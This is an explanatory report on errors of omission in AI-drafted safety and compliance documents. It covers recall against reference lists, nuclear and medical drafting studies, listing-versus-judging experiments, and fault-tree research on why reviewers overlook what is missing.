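# Detecting omissions in AI-generated compliance and safety documents

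## What counts as an omission, and complete relative to what

Manufacturers of medical devices, drugs, cars and industrial machinery write documents that guide or justify their safety decisions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce first drafts of these documents. A careful reader can challenge a false or misplaced statement in a draft, but an error of omission, where the draft lacks something it should contain, leaves the reader no sentence to challenge.

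The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described one such gap in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan drug maker that had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records. The firm had distributed its products without process validation, the legally required work of establishing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a sound product. It told FDA that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. This is only the firm's account, and the letter does not establish what the firm asked or what the agent wrote. But a company that uses the same system to list its duties and write its procedures has no way to notice a duty that is missing from both.

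### The documents, with a pump as the example

Engineers call a document of this kind an artifact. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient at a set rate, needs several. The pump and test figures in this example are hypothetical.

A checklist sets out items that someone must confirm one by one. Two lines from the pump's might read:

- Confirm that an alarm sounds when air enters the infusion line.
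- Confirm that an alarm sounds when a blockage stops the flow.

A test plan states which tests the engineers will run, under what conditions, and what result counts as a pass:

- Clamp the line while the pump runs at 1 millilitre per hour. Pass: the blockage alarm sounds within ten minutes.
- Open the pump door during an infusion. Pass: no drug flows.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FDA, in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, recommends that manufacturers submit one, and divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them:

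- Claim and argument: opening the door cannot release the drug, because a clamp closes the line before the door unlocks.
- Evidence: test report 12, in which engineers opened the door 200 times and measured no flow.

Engineers derive the checklist, test plan and safety case from the hazard analysis, which identifies the pump's hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm) and their causes. One hazard in the FDA guidance is free flow, the uncontrolled flow of the drug, which can start when someone places the pump much higher than the point where the line enters the body. If free flow is missing from the hazard analysis, it will probably be missing from the other three documents too.

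### Omission and commission

Software engineers distinguished omissions from errors of commission before language models existed. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta used a scheme in which an omission leaves important information unstated, while an error of commission adds incorrect, redundant or ambiguous information. They sorted omissions into missing functions, performance figures, operating environments and interfaces. For example, a pump specification is missing a performance figure if it sets no time limit for the blockage alarm, and part of the operating environment if it gives no temperature range.

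Omissions can outnumber other errors. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark built on the revision history of real software proposals, 58.0% of the deficiencies were omissions; the rest were ambiguity, inconsistency and ineffectiveness. Research on generated text has mostly focused on hallucination (a generated statement that is untrue) instead. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter searched the 2025 papers of a leading language-technology conference and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

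In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) explains why fabrications and omissions call for different checks. A lawyer can look up a citation to find out whether an AI tool invented it, but nothing in the text points to a controlling precedent that the tool missed. Williams concludes that the only way to find the precedent is to redo the work. This is a little too strong, because some omissions are visible in the text, as when a pump specification refers to a "maintenance mode" but never defines it. A reviewer who already has a list of what the document must contain can also check the draft against it without redoing the work. Williams's conclusion holds when the text shows no sign of the gap and the reviewer has no such list.

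### What can be missing

The clearest kind of omission is a missing item. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* gives an invented but realistic example of an AI-drafted lockout procedure, the steps that isolate a machine from its energy sources before anyone reaches into it. The draft covers shutdown, isolation, locks and restart, but has no step for the air pressure still stored in the machine.

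A document can also include an item but omit a condition attached to it. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, used two language models to turn 30 food-safety provisions into 60 test specifications, which ten students trained in software engineering reviewed. One provision covers imported food whose label names a responsible person in Canada. The name must follow the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", with their French equivalents, unless the label gives the food's geographic origin. The draft required the name and business address but omitted the bilingual wording. Of the reviewers' 30 comments on completeness, 8 reported a whole requirement missing, 13 a missing clause, and 4 a missing variant, such as a type of meat. These comments are better evidence of the forms that gaps take than of how often they occur now, because 94.2% of the reviewers' completeness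 ratings were in the top two of five grades and newer models have replaced both of those tested.

The same pattern appears in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for vehicle hazard analysis, where models often identified the main malfunction but omitted the circumstances that make it dangerous, such as a slippery road, a curve or poor visibility. The equivalent omission for the pump is a blockage test that doesn't specify a flow rate. Pressure builds slowly at a low rate, so a pump may pass the test at a high rate but sound its alarm far too late for a patient on a slow infusion.

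A third gap is a missing link to evidence. The pump's safety case may state that the door clamp works but cite no test report. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify the precise documents that offer evidence of conformity and say where they are in the file, so the missing link is itself a defect under European law.

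Missing counter-evidence is harder to see because the argument can look complete without it. Suppose the engineers ran the door test on an earlier clamp and the drug flowed twice, or a hospital has since complained of free flow. A safety case that cites only the 200 clean openings still has a claim, an argument and evidence, and every sentence in it is true. The European regulation calls for the results of *all* verification and validation tests, so the favorable ones alone are not enough. The FDA compares safety cases with data from pumps already on the market.

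### Exclusions with a reason

Not every absence is an error, because, as Reiter points out, most generated texts summarise their input and a text needs only the content its purpose requires. A safety document must also make its exclusions visible. The European regulation requires the manufacturer to list the safety and performance requirements that apply to the device and explain why the others do not. A manufacturer that has run no new tests must explain why, for example that it already tested identical materials for an earlier version legally on the market.

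A pump file with no test of the tubing's effect on living tissue may be sound if it explains why the test wasn't needed, but without that explanation it is defective. "We ran no new test because the tubing is identical to that of the previous model" is a justified exclusion, and a reviewer can check whether the tubing really is identical. If the stated reason is wrong, the file contains an error of commission, which is much easier to catch than an omission. A gap marker, an explicit note that the draft could not address a required topic, also makes the absence visible, but it marks the work as unfinished.

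### Three references for completeness

To judge whether a document is complete, a reviewer needs some idea of what belongs in it. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023), a paper on software requirements, separates internal completeness, which a reader can judge from the requirements alone, from external completeness, which depends on outside sources of knowledge. External completeness is always relative, because those sources may have gaps and the reviewer may not know of every source that matters. In practice, the reviewer works from a reference list of obligations, each of which is one thing the document must address, such as a legal clause, a requirement or a hazard. The source of these obligations affects how much a check against the list can establish.

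The easiest reference to check against is a source document. Suppose a pump's engineers have written 40 numbered requirements and a model drafts a test plan from them. The reviewer looks for a test for each requirement, and after the fortieth has checked the plan against everything the engineers wrote. This check won't find a requirement that the engineers themselves left out.

A standard or a law is also finite, but its readers have to decide what it requires. Hassani and colleagues describe a provision that inspectors must determine the quantity of a packaged liquid on the assumption that the liquid is at 20 °C. One model drafted a specification under which the system refuses any measurement at another temperature. A reviewer thought the provision called for measuring the liquid at its existing temperature and calculating its volume at 20 °C. A draft that meets one of these obligations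 may omit the other. Readers also have to decide which law applies. *EHS Today* answers the request for a "compliant" safety policy with "Compliance with what?", since US federal, Californian and Canadian rules differ. Once a competent person has fixed the jurisdiction and the reading, a reviewer can go through every clause, though the result holds only for that reading.

The FDA guidance lists dozens of pump hazards and causes under eight headings, from electrical faults to use errors, and includes damage by pets and pests. But the agency offers these lists as examples and tells manufacturers to identify any additional hazardous situations for their own device. A reviewer can check a draft exhaustively against the FDA's lists, but not against everything that could go wrong with a particular pump in a particular hospital. Because counting items can't establish completeness against such an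 open-ended reference, the guidance recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the process of finding hazards was thorough.

### Recall, and the practices around it

Where a reference list exists, counting is useful, and the measure is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{obligations on the list that the artifact addresses}}{\text{all obligations on the list}}$$

If the draft test plan addresses 34 of the pump's 40 listed requirements, its recall is 34/40, or 0.85, and the reviewer can name the six that are missing. If the list should have included ten more requirements, none of which the draft addresses, recall against the full list would be 34/50, or 0.68. The reviewer would still report 0.85, which is the correct recall for the list of 40.

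The completeness score also depends on how finely the list divides its obligations. A provision on egg products in the study by Hassani and colleagues sets a minimum solids content for liquid and frozen egg, a maximum water content for dried egg, and maximums for two kinds of bacterial count in all three products. That makes four limits, or nine if each product has its own entries. A draft that omits one bacterial limit, and only for dried egg, scores 8/9 on the longer list. On the shorter list it scores 3/4 or 4/4, depending on how strict the reviewer is.

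Williams doubts that recall applies to generated documents, because lawyers use it for searches through a fixed collection of files, where the total is known, while a generated document is a single piece of writing and not a sample from anything. This is a good objection to using recall for prediction, since engineers can infer little about the next test plan from a recall of 0.85 on this one. But it doesn't apply to counting how many items on an agreed list a single draft addresses.

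Several practices provide information for such counts. Traceability means recording trace links, each connecting an obligation to the part of the artifact that addresses it. The FDA guidance recommends traceability to show that every identified hazardous situation has at least one control, though a link can look valid when it isn't. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as requirements, branches of the software code or usage scenarios, that the tests exercise. Independent review is assessment by people or tools that did not produce the artifact and do not share its author's incentives or sources. The European regulation addresses incentives by requiring that the outside bodies that assess devices may not design them or advise their makers, and that their assessors' pay may not depend on the result.

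### Mentioning an obligation and meeting it

The word "addresses" in the definition of recall is ambiguous, and a comparison of Bengali and English answers shows how much its interpretation can matter. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) gave three language models 157 everyday tasks, such as troubleshooting and digital safety, in English, in Bengali, and in Bengali mixed with English terms. Before running any model, he fixed a list of required information units for each task. He marked a unit as critical if its absence alone would create a serious safety risk, defeat the task, or distort the conclusion. A language-model judge scored the 1,413 responses and, when a unit earned no credit, recorded whether the content was absent, wrong, or present but insufficient.

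Roy's main measure was the share of critical units that a response left out entirely. This share differed by 0.003 between Bengali and English, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to +0.015, so he detected no language gap in omissions. Fulfilment, however, was worse in Bengali, where the average score on critical units was 0.050 lower and the share of tasks answered fully and without unsupported assertions was 0.093 lower. This gap came entirely from the two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B; OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol showed none. Qwen received less than full credit on 35 critical units in English and 67 in Bengali, and only 5 of the additional 32 were outright omissions.

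One task asked what to do first when files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open, a common sign of an attack. Qwen's English answer met both critical units by saying to disconnect the computer from the internet and leave the affected files alone. Its Bengali answer omitted the instruction to disconnect. It did discuss the files, but advised removing any virus and restoring the system to an earlier date, which can destroy the evidence. Counting only omissions would miss this second failure.

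The null result calls for some caution because omission rates were at or below 0.030 for every model in every language, which left little room for a difference to appear. The requests were also short, and Roy derived their required content from the prompt, a closed reference, so we can't assume that omission rates would be as low in a long hazard analysis. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in 79 of 81 cases on the most important distinction, whether a critical unit was absent or merely inadequate.

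Roy uses "omitted" more narrowly than this report does above. His scheme classes a safeguard without its condition as present but insufficient, while a safety document reviewer would count the condition as missing. Either way, mentioning an obligation does not satisfy it. For example, a line in the pump's test plan that reads "verify the blockage alarm" names the requirement but gives no flow rate or time limit. If 7 of the plan's 34 matching tests are like that, recall is 34/40, or 0.85, for obligations mentioned and 27/40, or about 0.68, for obligations met.

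## What AI drafts leave out and how the gaps arise

In February 2026 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, published *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of AI drafting on a real type of safety document. The researchers used AI to generate one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, a document that describes a planned nuclear facility, its hazards and the systems that keep it safe. The chapter gives a general description of the plant and an overview of its safety case. The plant was a hypothetical, generic gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test building for experimental reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat.

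The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation. It splits the source documents into passages, searches for those that best match a request, and passes them to the model to write from. The sources included system descriptions, engineering calculations and a failure analysis. The chapter's outline came from an industry guideline.

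Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found that it lacked critical information about the facility. It had few numbers, no tables or figures, and no clear account of the systems' safety classes. It also contained false statements, such as a reactor power of 600 megawatts, which anyone who knows the building's 20-megawatt limit can see is wrong. But a reviewer would notice that the shutdown margin (a measure of how firmly the controls can hold the reactor off) was missing only by knowing that the chapter should include it.

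The analysts estimated, without a timed comparison, that the draft would still save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues don't report how many items were missing. The saving will be smaller if finding those items takes longer than the analysts assumed.

### A missing protection system

The team also used one prompt to have the Microsoft tool and two newer chatbots write a section on the plant's major structures. They scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 meaning "adequate".

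| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

ChatGPT's section did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a reading such as power or temperature goes outside its limits. It still scored 3 for technical semantics, while the Microsoft tool's section, which described the system in general terms, scored 2. Each score covers the whole section, so this omission may not have determined ChatGPT's score. Claude's section gave the shutdown conditions and the voting logic and scored 5. However, it paired two-out-of-four voting with only three channels, which a reviewer should question.

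Whether ChatGPT made an error of omission depends on the list used to check the draft. The guideline's outline for this section lists the reactor building, the auxiliary and support buildings, the cooling towers and systems, and any co-located facilities. It does not list the protection system, so a reviewer would notice the omission only by checking against a list of the reactor's safety systems. The Idaho team evidently expected the system to appear, since they cited its absence as a weakness.

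Similarly, leaving the air alarm out of a section on the infusion pump's housing is harmless if another section covers the alarm, but serious if none does. Finding out which is true requires checking the whole document, and the Microsoft tool's feature for this wasn't working during the trial.

### The 208-page draft

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a larger demonstration with the same generic reactor. A tool from the company Everstar converted the reactor's preliminary safety analysis into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial plants. The tool produced 208 pages in a day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The Department also claims that it "comprehensively identified missing or incomplete information" needed for the application.

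Supporting the word "comprehensively" would require an independent list of the gaps in the source documents and a count of how many the tool found. The U.S. Department of Energy gives no such recall figure. It says that an expert evaluated the output for missing information, among other things, and that a rubric for grading the tool is still in development.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) also gives no figure, but it offers some reason to think the tool can find gaps of a known kind, because experts had written instructions specifying what each section required and the tool could consult federal regulations. The expert reviewer considered the result comparable to a "Revision 0" document, the first of many versions. A Department spokesperson attributed the draft's incompleteness to its preliminary sources and said that it was "not a failure of the tool". That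 explanation may be fair, but it doesn't make the application any more complete.

### Content that never reached the model

Missing source information also explains some of the gaps in the Idaho chapter. The engineers had not yet settled several standard values, including the shutdown margin, so the model could at best have marked them as undecided without inventing them.

A study of aircraft engines shows more clearly how much the sources matter. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) compared AI-written fault reports with and without material from a failure modes and effects analysis, a table of the ways each part can fail, with causes and consequences. The reports covered 70.6% of the expected causal chains with this material and 34.3% without it. Even the less complete reports scored above 0.90 for consistency with the sensor evidence and above 0.94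 for agreement with the diagnosis they had to explain. A reviewer who checked only whether the statements matched the data would have seen little difference between the two sets.

Retrieval can lose information that the sources contain. The Idaho team generated the section on major structures repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. Their baseline used passages of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 300-token passages, the draft described the reactor building in depth but gave too little information on the cooling systems and other buildings. The 600-token draft contained the most standards and design details, and the 2,400-token draft repeated the description of the reactor building almost word for word.

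Neighbouring passages normally share some text so that a fact near a boundary keeps its context. When the team removed this overlap, the draft no longer reliably reached the structures at the end of the outline.

The search also scores how well each passage matches the request and discards those below a threshold. At a threshold of 100%, the draft was coherent but omitted the wind and snow loads, which had appeared at 80%. At 20%, it included features that many nuclear plants have, such as decontamination facilities, without a clear basis in the sources. These tests show that a strict threshold can cause omissions and a loose one can lead to unsupported additions. They don't establish how often either happens, because output varies between runs and the team reports repeat runs for only one of the five settings.

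One draft contained a note that certain dimensions were still to be confirmed from a named engineering report. The team counted such placeholders as a loss of quality, which is reasonable for a finished document. But for someone looking for omissions, the note is more useful than a smooth paragraph without the dimensions, because it shows the reader what is missing and where to look.

Tables and figures caused further gaps. The software that indexed the Idaho sources could process only text, but many of them gave parameters in tables and showed connections between systems in diagrams. The reviewers noticed that this information was missing. If the pump's specification gave the time limit for the blockage alarm at each flow rate in a scanned table, a test plan drafted this way could include the alarm test but none of the limits.

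A prompt can also fail to ask for what the reader needs. Sinha Roy and colleagues say that the team wrote the prompts without input from subject experts and probably missed some key topics. Elsewhere they say that experts had told the team what content to expect, so it is unclear how much the prompts contributed to the omissions. In the pump example, a request for "tests of all alarms" does not cover the door clamp, which prevents free flow without sounding an alarm.

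### Judging items and listing them

A model can have all the relevant information and still list only some of the items that belong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking models which of 15 English words satisfied a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, the model answered yes or no for each word separately. In the other, it had to list all the words that satisfied the rule. A program computed the correct answer to each of the 240 problems, so the reference list was complete.

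The researchers scored both tasks by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the listed items that belong:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A list with eight of the ten correct words and no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.89. The models first answered in one pass. The researchers then let the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, reason before answering 120 problems.

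| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Listing after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.48 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Chen and colleagues also tested models from the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Without reasoning, models were better at judging words than at listing them in every comparison. With reasoning, the gap fell to 0.008 for GPT-5.1, too small to distinguish from zero, and to 0.035 for Claude. Reasoning lets a model judge each word before it writes the list. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

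The researchers also asked three Qwen models to write the rule as a short program. When they ran these programs on the word lists, the F1 was between 0.98 and 1.00, even for the smallest model. So the poor lists did not come from misunderstanding the rule. This was an easy request, though, because the models only had to restate the rule in the prompt as code.

Stopping too soon explains only some of the errors. A version of Qwen2.5 without chat training listed 8.5 words on average where only 4.9 belonged, and it was no more accurate than the chat version. Small models also listed words that weren't among the 15. The researchers then replaced the free list with a checkbox for every word, so the model no longer had to decide when to stop. This raised the F1 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.40 to 0.53, still below the 0.76 it scored when judging words separately.

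Suppose a model has the pump's 40 written requirements and must decide which need a test at a low flow rate. It could list those that do all at once, or consider each requirement in turn. These results suggest that the second method works better, at least for a model that doesn't reason first. A rule such as "every requirement that sets a time or pressure limit" might also work. But no rule will produce a complete list of what could go wrong when a patient takes the pump home.

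In the closest experiment to this open-ended case, models had to list all the English words with a given meaning without seeing any candidates. The largest Qwen model found 58% of the matching words in a reference dictionary, and the smallest found 23%. The researchers didn't test whether reasoning helps on this task.

The approach was tested on software tests, where a model must work out the correct behaviour from a prose description. The gap between judging programs and writing tests for them narrowed from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.1 did not improve. The test suites failed mainly because they contained wrong or invented expectations and so rejected correct programs, which is a different fault from a test plan that omits a test.

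Chen and colleagues also have evidence from a system they ran for schools, in which models wrote questions and lists of acceptable answers. Among 2,586 failures on open-answer questions, a commercial evaluator attributed 316 to answers missing from the list and 33 to answers that didn't belong there, a ratio of about 10 to 1. But when the researchers reran the evaluator on the same items, it confirmed only 25% of its open-answer fail verdicts. They treat the ratio as a sign of which error is more common, not as a measured rate, and they offer no independent check of it.

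A model may also generate the right item and then drop it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of AI-written marking criteria, attributes incomplete coverage to how the model ranks candidate criteria, not to how it generates them. In the same way, a request for "the ten most important hazards" could lose free flow even though the model had produced it, and a longer list would recover it. The study also examined 30 criteria still missing on one development task, and 24 of them called for numerical figures. The Idaho reviewers had also complained of missing numbers.

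### Hazard lists from models and experts

Engineers can design a drafting tool so that the model does less open-ended listing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the commands that people and controllers give to a system. The model first lists the controllers and their commands. Software then creates four entries for each command, and the model must either fill each entry with an unsafe case or explain why none applies.

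For the pump's command to close the door clamp, the four entries would be:

- The clamp doesn't close when someone opens the door.
- The clamp closes during an infusion that should continue.
- The clamp closes after the door has already opened.
- The clamp closes but releases too soon.

A model cannot skip any of these four, but it can fail to list a command. If it omits the pharmacist who sets the pump's dose limits, the software creates no entries for the pharmacist's mistakes.

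Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an infusion pump, an emergency braking system and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Every command gets the same four entries, so the difference must come from how many commands the models listed or how many entries they marked as not applicable.

These counts don't measure recall, because without an independent list of the pump's unsafe commands, nobody can say how many real ones are missing from the 45, or even from the 183. Entries marked "not applicable" also need checking. In the analyses by another model, DeepSeek-V3, eight answers broke off partway, and the software recorded those entries as not applicable. The log shows that the answers were cut off, but a reader who doesn't consult it could mistake the entries for reasoned exclusions.

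One comparison with experts favours the model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) used worked examples from the STPA handbook, in which experts had recorded which hazards can lead to which losses. The model judged 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems. For a radiation therapy machine, it found every link in the handbook (100% recall) but also proposed links not in the handbook. The researchers reviewed links absent from the handbook's examples and concluded that several were valid and that the experts had missed them.

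This is good evidence that an expert's list can be incomplete, though the researchers themselves decided which extra links were valid. The model received both the hazards and the losses and only had to link them, which in Chen and colleagues' terms is judging rather than listing. The result therefore doesn't show how many hazards the model would find on its own.

Omissions in a hazard entry can affect later steps of the analysis. In the vehicle benchmark *SAFARI*, models left out road and visibility conditions that help determine how easily a driver could avoid a crash. Models also often misjudged how easily the driver could do so, and one such error can change the safety level that the standard assigns to the hazard.

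### Omission rates in medicine, for AI and for people

Omissions are a known problem in many kinds of generated text. Some medical papers claim they are a bigger problem than hallucinations, but Reiter knows of no papers in other fields that do. Medicine also has some of the best measurements of omissions, because researchers can ask several physicians what a particular case required.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases drawn from real requests by general physicians for specialist advice. Each case came with a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians independently rated each action's benefit and harm. Failing to recommend an appropriate action counted as an omission, and the omission counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

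The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four specialised clinical tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every system.

Two features of the scoring probably raise the share of omissions. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omitted actions were counselling or follow-up, which a model or a physician might not consider part of the question. Asking explicitly for complete recommendations helped the general-purpose models but made the specialised clinical tools worse, possibly because their makers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

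High precision is a poor guide to recall even when the reference list is complete. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) used Formula 1 race data, from which a program can derive every fact that mattered to a strategic decision. Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the frontier models, at 0.89, so a reviewer who only verified each sentence would have rated it best. But it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and ranked last when the score combined precision and coverage.

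Clinical notes are closer to compliance documents because other people rely on them as a record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three published audits of notes that AI systems drafted from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors, but these percentages don't measure how many notes have a gap. In a separate census of 565 notes from three commercial products, the same group found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of the notes. The largest category was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

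Human authors leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts. Other researchers use these notes as reference answers. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and in the first collection missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades.

This finding undermines the use of a human-written document as a complete reference. A manufacturer that checks an AI hazard analysis for a new pump against the one its engineers wrote for the previous pump will miss any hazard that both leave out. The 98 notes were not necessarily all clinically inadequate, because a concise note may properly leave out some of what was said. The finding also doesn't show that clinicians do worse than the commercial products, since the two audits used different standards.

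Wu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they scored people and models on the same cases. In a randomised trial, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI assistance. Those who had access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with only conventional resources, on a score that combined precision and recall and gave more weight to severe errors. They still did worse than leading models alone, and they often left out appropriate recommendations that the assistant had shown them. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's answers, so each had covered some things that the other missed.

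## Why human reviewers miss what is absent

A gap in an AI draft does little harm if a reviewer finds it before anyone relies on the document. The common view is that reviewers catch false statements but seldom notice omissions. This view rests partly on a logical argument that applies to any reviewer, however skilled. Experiments testing whether people overlook omissions more often than false statements have had mixed results.

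### What a reviewer can prove without a list

Chen and colleagues, whose word-list experiments compared judging with listing, also consider what a perfect judge could achieve as a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer of the infusion pump's hazard analysis can always judge correctly whether a given hazard belongs in it. The draft lists 12 hazards.

1. Any false entry must be one of the 12. The reviewer judges each in turn and finds every false one.
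2. A missing hazard is not among the 12, so the reviewer has to think of it before judging it.
3. The reviewer thinks of 30 more candidates, judges them all and adds those that belong.
4. Now imagine two pumps. The 42 candidates include every hazard of the first pump. The second pump has the same hazards and one more, which is that the magnet of a nearby MRI scanner can stop its motor. The reviewer never thought of the magnet, so all 42 judgments come out the same for both pumps. Nothing the reviewer has learned can reveal which pump is on the table.

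In symbols, let $D$ be the items in the draft and $Q$ the further candidates that the reviewer names. Two possible correct lists, $S_1$ and $S_2$, look identical to the reviewer whenever

$$S_1 \cap (D \cup Q) = S_2 \cap (D \cup Q)$$

and they can still differ in any item outside $D$ and $Q$. Even a perfect judge of single items therefore can't certify that nothing is missing.

The argument applies only when the reviewer can't check every candidate outside the draft and has no guarantee that the candidates already judged cover everything. This is true of an open-ended list such as the pump's hazards, but not of a test plan that the reviewer checks against the 40 written requirements.

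Knowing the total number of items helps a little. A reviewer who knows from the specification that the pump has 14 alarms can tell that a test plan covering 13 is missing one, but still has to find out which.

Chen and colleagues caution that this result rules out proof of completeness but doesn't prevent a reviewer from noticing an omission. A nurse who has worked near an MRI scanner might think of the magnet at once. The result applies to both people and machines, so it doesn't show which of them will notice more. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and may add hazards that don't belong while searching for the missing ones.

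Reviews that only correct what is on the page do not increase what a document covers. Suppose a draft lists 30 hazards, of which 24 belong, and a complete list would have 40. Its precision is 24/30, or 0.80, and its recall is 24/40, or 0.60. After a perfect reviewer deletes the six false entries, precision rises to 1.00 but recall stays at 0.60, however many more rounds of the same review follow. The document now reads better, which may well make people more confident in it, but it still omits 16 hazards.

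### A fault tree with branches removed

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the classic experiments on how well people sense that an analysis is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure, in this case a car that wouldn't start, and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

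*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch of a fault tree. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed.

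Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39.0% under starting, ignition and mischief. If students whose tree lacked those three branches had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems", raising it to about 46.8%, but they put 14.0% there.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Expected share |
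|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Participants attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were absent. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start at all. This second result is more worrying for a safety document, because a hazard analysis of the pump that omitted all the use errors might make the pump seem safer than it is, as well as misdirecting readers' attention towards electrical faults.

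Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people judged a branch of the tree more important when it was split into two. An AI draft that splits electrical faults into ten entries but groups use errors into one could have a similar effect, although these experiments didn't test that.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did slightly better than this description suggests. To allow fully for the missing branches, they needed to raise "other" by 38.1 percentage points, and they raised it by 15.5, or about 41% of the way. The students who saw the same pruned tree went about 16% of the way. There were only 29 mechanics in the two groups together, so this advantage may be partly chance. Even if it is real, the experienced mechanics still allowed for less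 than half of what was missing.

The experiment has limits as a test of reviewers. The expected shares come from other participants' estimates rather than breakdown records. The researchers didn't ask participants to name the missing branches, and most adults could surely have said that ignition trouble stops a car if asked. Most importantly, the researchers never added a false branch to see whether people would catch it. The results therefore show that people badly underestimate what is missing, but not that they are worse at this than at spotting errors in what is present.

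### Why the missing branches don't come to mind

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is availability. People judge how common a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings none to mind. The second is ambiguity, which arises when a cause could fit more than one branch. In the car tree, cold weather appears as a reason for both a weak battery and thick engine oil, so a reader without the engine branch could reasonably attribute every cold-weather failure to the battery. The third is credibility. People may trust the tree and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

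To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow used the cover story to vary the tree's credibility, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. They found that availability was a broad cause of the bias, and that ambiguity added to the bias where the tree's design allowed for ambiguity. Credibility had no detectable effect on the estimates, even though participants had clear ideas of what a credible tree should contain.

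If the fault-tree results carry over to AI drafts, telling reviewers to distrust the drafts won't help much on its own, because a skeptical reader of the pump's hazard analysis still has to remember that hospitals have MRI scanners.

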